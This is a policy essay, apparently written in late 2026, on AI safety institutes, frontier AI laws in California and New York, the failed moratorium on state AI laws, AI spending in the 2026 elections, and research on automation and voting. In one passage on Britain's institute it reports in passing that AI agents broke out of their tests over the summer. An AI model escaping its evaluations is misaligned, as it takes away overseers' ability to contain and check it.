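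The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so if it publishes a damning report about one model, the company may not share the next. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders can't easily check.

Labour won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In March 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark still told MPs that the government aimed to legislate (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By July, when asked about statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ministers lost little by waiting, because the companies didn't want new duties and very few voters would have noticed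 the missing bill.

On February 14, 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wrote to Onwurah that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The government added that the institute would not work on freedom of speech. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, so Britain probably also wanted a body that the new American government could work with.

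When ministers explained the change, they said they expected the renamed institute to raise public confidence in AI and so encourage people to use it, according to Sims. They saw the public more as customers than as voters demanding protection.

Along with its new name, the institute gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute saw this as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). The change narrowed the UK institute's work, but it also gave it allies in defence and intelligence who can help protect its budget when the government is looking for cuts.

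### What happened to the American institute under Trump

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This ended the requirement that companies report their safety tests, the only compulsory part of the arrangement. The institute kept its old name until June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to be industry's main contact in government and to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

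CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and it began comparing Chinese models with American ones. The administration disliked regulation but evidently found testing useful. Voters seem to have had little to do with saving it.

A new director of CAISI, the US center, took over in April 2026 and lost the job within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

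On September 29 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The same day, the administration unveiled an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised it as an alternative to regulating the companies, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). By early November the administration hadn't explained how it would check that companies were keeping to the accord.

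In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would go to work for Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers. Former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money and influence. Both could happen, since a well-funded body can still keep its results secret. Without published reports, voters and members of Congress can't judge how good the testing is, which makes it harder for them to demand improvements.

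### Attempts to give CAISI a law of its own

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. In the Senate, the voluntary testing bill led by Republican Todd Young and co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell would also write the centre into law.

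Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still provide less money than the law authorises, and a president could leave the director's job empty. Neither bill would let the centre force companies to provide their models. A unanimous vote was possible partly because the bill imposed so few obligations.

OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. If testing is voluntary, a stronger CAISI gives the company a respected outside opinion on its models at little risk. The company might not welcome an inspector who could stop a release.

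### Europe started with a law

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, also by executive decision. But the Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Basis for its work | Ministers' decision | Administration's decision | AI Act |
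| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can fine a developer | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Who could remove its role | Ministers | The administration | EU legislators |

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the enforcement powers over general-purpose models weren't due to start until August 2026, more than two years after Britain's institute began testing frontier models. Because the technology changes so fast, there is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary body and passing a law once officials understand what to ask for. The British institute's founding paper described roughly that plan, but Britain hasn't passed the law.

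Other governments copied the British and American idea. Canada, Japan and Singapore welcomed the British launch, while the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice". In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Members can share testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network can't oblige a country or company to do anything.

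### Britain's institute in late 2026

The British institute has served under three prime ministers from two parties. ABC News put the $10 million a year that its American counterpart, CAISSI, receives at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, more than CAISSI would receive in ten years at its present rate.

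That announcement contains the clearest example of a British minister citing public concern. The chancellor, John Healey, said he understood and shared "the concerns of working people". But those concerns were mostly about jobs, and he promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. He justified the much larger sum for the institute by the need to stay at the forefront of understanding AI's risks. The same package included a separate biosecurity laboratory that will get up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so another British safety body will depend on the companies' cooperation.

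Pressure for legal powers has grown since AI agents broke out of their tests over the summer. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider regulation if it seemed the right way to ensure testing before release (ITPro, *Reports*). He also stressed that it was unusual for Britain to see frontier models before the public did, which gives ministers a reason to be careful about upsetting the companies. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

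The institute now puts pressure on ministers too. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs about the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute had also reported one of the summer's incidents. On November 29 its directors wrote to the prime minister, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). One director, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023.

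The next day, Burnham warned a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). That afternoon his office published the directors' letter and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Sunak's government had wanted officials who could judge the danger for themselves. Three years later, those officials were advising a Labour prime minister but still couldn't make a company hand over a model.

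## What has advocacy won in laws and elections?

Two American states now have binding safety laws for frontier AI, whereas Britain's institute can't make a company hand over a model. Legislators who shared campaigners' fears of a catastrophe wrote both laws, but each state's governor insisted on a weaker version. Campaigners have been more successful at blocking a law than at passing one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws. Groups on both sides then spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but it is hard to find a race that the issue of AI decided.

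### California's two attempts

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in California's senate, introduced SB 1047, a bill to stop frontier models from causing mass harm. One of its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write a bill and lobby for it, was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to keep the ability to switch off their models, and would have made them liable if their models caused harm. It would also have required an outside audit every year.

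Companies won changes to the bill while the legislature was still considering it. On August 15, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, after advice from industry, according to Bustamante. ITPro's *California’s AI bill is dead in the water* says the August amendments came from Anthropic's comments and also replaced criminal charges for perjury with civil ones. Anthropic also won a change ensuring that developers would be punished only if their models harmed the public, but it still declined to clearly support or oppose the final bill, according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported it.

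SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This objection would also justify a broader law, which the companies would have liked even less. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the burden was small, since most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

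Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which built on a June report from a state working group on AI policy. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the law as protecting the public and helping the industry grow. Large developers must publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), and most of the law took effect in January 2026.

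SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause. Wiener advertised this, ending one message about his amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. A requirement for yearly outside audits lasted longer, and was still in the bill when a California State Assembly committee analyzed it, with a delay to let an auditing industry develop. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the requirement, which would have taken effect in 2030, was dropped late in the process, and warns that catching a company would now depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

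Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the bill's penalties with those in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million.

SB 53 probably wouldn't exist without SB 1047, so the groups behind the first bill deserve some credit for the second. But they didn't decide what was in it. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and after the veto of SB 1047 he knew roughly what Newsom would sign. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which made it harder for other companies to call the law unworkable, and none of this required voters to pay attention.

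### How New York's governor rewrote a bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it.

After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can agree to sign it if lawmakers promise to pass a second bill with the changes she wants. Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills she has received, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

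Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes a document in which Hochul had crossed out the original text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. Bores negotiated some of his provisions back in, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19. In March 2026 she signed the agreed changes, which delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

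| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers developers with | Models costing over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Bans release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
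| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The most important provision lost was the ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous, which both original bills included (second row). Under both final laws, a company must describe its precautions and report what goes wrong, but it decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

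Hochul almost certainly obtained these changes, but her reasons are less certain. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul could also reasonably argue that companies should face the same rules in New York and California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) still counts the deal as a partial win for legislators, since they got more than California had.

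Governor Hochul signed the weakened frontier AI bill less than a year before an election. If she had expected many New Yorkers to base their votes on frontier AI, she would have had a reason to keep the stronger version. Seven months later, with data centres unpopular across the country, she halted permits for the biggest ones.

### The ban on state AI laws

While those bills were moving, Congress nearly kept them from taking effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

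Businesses wanted the moratorium because states were considering so many different rules. A coalition letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced at the state and local level that year. It warned that companies selling one product nationwide would have to follow the strictest states' rules everywhere. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

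Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had to rewrite the proposed AI moratorium as a condition of federal money for broadband and AI. This "backfired", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The condition was meant to apply to $500 million, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, which gave rural Republicans a reason to object.

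By the last weekend of June, opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists, as long as they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to Senate leaders to object to the new text. That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal, and a few hours later the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill.

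The fight over the moratorium was much closer than the 99 to 1 vote to remove it suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, the Democrats would have had 50 votes, one short of a majority. Then Susan Collins of Maine joined them. After that the moratorium was probably lost, and there was little reason to keep defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and the only senator who didn't was Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement.

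### Who deserves the credit?

The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis claim most of the credit for defeating the moratorium. They spent that Monday urging Bannon's audience, which Republicans worry about in primaries, to call their senators. Davis said 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts, Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. That is 90 per senator if spread evenly. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn directly, and Davis lobbied the White House to keep Trump quiet. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it in public, so Republican senators could not cite his support to defend an unpopular vote.

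Some of their opponents agree. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists gave Nguyen the same explanation, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic AI risk and was on the winning side. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. The timing partly supports Bannon, because the moratorium seemed to have enough votes on Monday morning but not by that night. But Axios credits the many groups that spent the same day attacking the compromise as a threat to Tennessee's own laws.

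Bannon's campaign also targeted a proposal that others, probably governors most of all, had already weakened. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a letter that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, organised among Republican governors. Her opposition is hard to attribute to left-wing hostility to business. State officials also had their own power to protect, whether or not voters cared. Angela Paxton, a Republican in the Texas Senate, told Transformer she realised that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law she had just helped pass (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

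Children's-safety groups and artists gave Blackburn her reasons. The bereaved parents who wrote to Congress included Megan Garcia, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Nashville's musicians had won a state law, the ELVIS Act, against AI copies of their voices. Cruz offered exemptions for exactly these two causes, which is good evidence that they mattered. Blackburn talked about children, performers and authors on the Senate floor.

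AI safety groups did a lot of the organising. Encode AI (2025) led a coalition of more than 140 organisations with children's charities such as Common Sense Media. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped to bring together 260 state legislators and gather 25,000 petitions, though these figures don't show how much the work affected the result. The safety groups' main worry, that AI could cause a catastrophe, hardly featured in the debate. Mowshowitz, who shares that worry, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that it had essentially nothing to do with the result. The Transformer writer behind *Who really won the moratorium fight?* had complained on the Monday that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight. The movement won this one less than 24 hours later, largely with other people's arguments.

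A coalition like this can agree to block a law much more easily than it can agree on a new one. The AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* quotes Amba Kak: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Bannon, the teachers' unions and the Future of Life Institute would probably want very different AI laws.

### Preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, in late 2025, to ban state AI laws by adding the ban to a defence spending bill that Congress had to pass. More than 250 organisations objected, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

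Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told officials to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge in court. States with listed laws could lose broadband money, much as they could have under Cruz's plan. A summary of the order accompanies the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. The order didn't repeal any state law, and Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports.

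Supporters of preemption in Congress now offer something in exchange. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. The House hasn't voted on the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft.

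So far, the states have kept their laws. The fight has partly moved to the courts, where Colorado's AI law was in dispute by October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, was still arguing in late November that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democratic takeover of Congress, though a federal standard is now more likely.

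Advocates have twice helped stop Congress from preempting state AI laws. Supporters of preemption initially offered nothing in return, but now offer federal audits.

### What polls were used for

AI campaigners frequently cite polls. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that public support often comes years before a law and that this was happening with AI safety. MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, used polling to promote the petition against a moratorium on state AI laws.

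Some legislators cite polls too. In November 2025, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote a letter opposing both the defence-bill plan and Trump's expected order. Matsui (2025) quoted a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey supports her position less than it seems to, because someone who wants "the government" to have rules might be happy for Washington to write them and for the states to stay out. Her use of the poll also isn't evidence that it led her to adopt that position.

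Polls had a clearer effect on campaign advertising. In October 2026 a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, commissioned surveys in four competitive House districts. Voters there were more concerned about attempts to block state AI rules than about data centres, though few had probably thought about preemption before a pollster explained it. The group then planned $4 million of advertisements attacking four Republicans who had voted for the budget bill containing the moratorium, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). Those votes may not show support for the moratorium, since the bill was huge and at least one other Republican hadn't noticed the moratorium was in it.

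### AI money in the 2026 elections

The industry tried to influence elections mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing and wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

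Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave millions to a connected non-profit, on condition that the money wasn't spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). AI companies and their executives were therefore funding both sides, so this wasn't simply the industry against the public.

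AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. The biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't gain much of an ally. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

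After that, the AI groups spent more cautiously. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The table lists some of the races where AI money was prominent. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and those in the first two rows come from Stan.

| Race | AI money | Result |
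|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
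| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

### Why a win doesn't show that AI decided the race

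Every Republican in that table lost, whichever side of the AI debate was paying. Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado, where Evans lost, but its own candidate in Alabama lost the same night. Democrats were winning across the country, which explains both results better than AI does. That probably explains much of the South Carolina result too, although the winner there, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

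*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and online advertisements that mostly avoided AI. Persuading a voter with an advertisement about something else doesn't reveal her opinion of AI. Guardrails Alliance, however, campaigned openly on AI and backed the winner in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who wants a federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. His victory shows that a candidate can hold those views and win a swing state in a good year for his party.

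Groups can also make themselves look powerful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 21 or 22 wins out of 25, a success rate of about 86%, even if its spending changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

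The money might still work by frightening legislators. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and that effect wouldn't show up in election results. But legislators have to see the money as dangerous, and it looks less dangerous after November. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Better evidence would come from showing AI advertisements in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with votes in areas that didn't get them.

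### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has spent much less and taken a different approach. Its staff meet British politicians one at a time, explain why some AI researchers fear human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. This is inside advocacy, which means persuading officials directly. The group also does outside advocacy by helping members of the public write to their MPs. It wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence.

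The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules. That's a lot of support for a view that few politicians had expressed in public two years earlier, and ControlAI can take most of the credit because it approached the signatories and kept the list. But a backbencher risks very little by signing. Ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and most of the signatories weren't ministers.

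The campaign hasn't changed the law. A British company can still train and release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Labour still hasn't introduced its promised bill on frontier AI, and the government has refused to back a ban on superintelligence. Andy Burnham's November statement on keeping humans in control sounds much like ControlAI's message, but the directors of the government's own institute had just written to him too.

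## Do workers threatened by automation demand protection?

ControlAI has had to persuade British politicians one at a time, because few voters are asking for limits on superintelligence. Job losses might create pressure without a campaign group, if workers who lose their jobs or fear losing them blame technology, want the government to act, and vote for a party that promises to. Researchers have tested each step, first for industrial robots and more recently for AI. Most people expect AI to destroy jobs, but workers at risk from machines often turn against foreigners rather than technology, and they don't agree on a remedy. Automation has still changed how people vote. In Western Europe it helped radical-right parties, even though they have no distinct policy on it.

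### How much harm can workers see?

AI hadn't caused mass unemployment by late 2026, and the clearest signs of harm were among young people. In August, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain part of the decline.

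Job applicants can't easily tell whether a hiring slowdown has harmed them. Suppose 1,000 graduates apply to a firm that used to hire 100 of them and now hires 80 because AI does some of the work. The firm now rejects 920 people instead of 900. Only 20 of the 920, about 2%, would have been hired without AI, and none of them can tell that they are among the 20. Welders laid off when a factory installs robots, by contrast, know why they lost their jobs.

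### Worry about other people's jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, about two-thirds of whom expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans, a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

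Warnings about AI job losses don't easily make people more worried. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). AI has improved a great deal since the study, so an early date might sound more believable now.

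Using AI doesn't necessarily frighten people either. In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI felt no more at risk and liked the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they were thinking of other people. The experiment ran in mid-2023, and the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* acknowledges that workers may feel more personally at risk as companies use AI more widely.

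### Blaming foreigners instead of machines

In a review of the research, Gallego and Kurer (2022) point out that voters may not understand how much each cause contributes to economic change, and may blame the wrong one. Wu (2022) looked for this in *Misattributed blame?*, using the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she accounted for the usual explanations of these views.

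The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In one version of the analysis, the coefficient linking automation risk to opposition to trade fell from 0.67 to 0.31 once Wu accounted for party, education and other factors. Automation risk had no clear link to wanting government to discourage outsourcing, although one would expect a link if workers blame foreigners for taking their jobs. Wu also infers blame from people's views on trade and immigration, but a worker could dislike imports for reasons unrelated to her job.

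In *Winners and Losers*, a book on attitudes to trade, the political scientist Diana Mutz traces much of the hostility to trade in 2016 to white voters' fears about status. In 2014, Democrats and Republicans held similar, strongly positive views of free trade agreements in Pew polls. By 2017–18, more than two-thirds of Democrats were still positive, compared with barely a third of Republicans. Jobs changed too slowly to explain this split, but Donald Trump's campaign against trade deals could explain it.

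Baobao Zhang's "No Rage Against the Machines" used three experiments to test whether correcting people's factual beliefs would reduce their opposition to trade. People kept their views against trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Telling them about automation also didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it, Zhang said in a summary published by the Berkman Klein Center (2019). These results don't prove that people can't come to blame automation instead, because a short survey message is weak compared with years of political speeches.

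### What do worried workers want?

Governments could compensate displaced workers, retrain them, or slow down the technology. *Technological risk and policy preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that most workers in Spain thought new technology was good for the workplace. Few people wanted to slow its adoption, but those who worried about the technology were more likely to. The paper found little evidence that people who were worried, or actually at risk, wanted more compensation.

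Other researchers have found the opposite on compensation. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In earlier surveys that Knotz (2025) reviews in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, workers who felt vulnerable also wanted more unemployment insurance and taxes on robots, and were less keen on education and training. That makes sense for workers who expect to lose their jobs soon, because unemployment benefits would help them at once, while retraining takes time and might not lead to a job.

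Experiments on generative AI haven't settled the disagreement. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected workers' support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

In an experiment, Battiston and colleagues randomly showed people an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, so pessimism about jobs probably didn't cause that increase.

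The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, which says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", is therefore a little misleading. A politician who warns about job losses might win agreement without making people more or less likely to act. Nearly 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% of the sample did. Some of that drop may be because the link came at the very end of the survey. Among 2,991 respondents surveyed again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any effect on policy preferences.

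### Robots and the radical right

The best-known evidence that automation changes votes comes from Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They studied Western European elections from the late 1990s to 2016. They couldn't simply compare people in their current jobs, because a man whom a robot had already pushed out of a factory and into a shop would look safe. Instead, they estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before the robots came, given characteristics such as skills and region. In simplified form, the measure is:

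exposure = (sum over all occupations of *chance of having that job* × *how easily machines can do it*) × *pace of robot adoption*

Suppose factory jobs score 0.8 for how easily machines can do them and office jobs score 0.3. Someone with a 60% chance of a factory job and a 40% chance of an office job scores 0.60. Someone with a 20% chance of a factory job and an 80% chance of an office job scores 0.40. Each score is then multiplied by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country, so if their country adopts robots twice as fast, both people's exposure doubles.

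People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. That is a big difference, since average support was about 5%. In the Nord region of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap reached 6.5 points. These are differences between groups, so they don't mean that robots added 3.5 points to the radical right's total vote.

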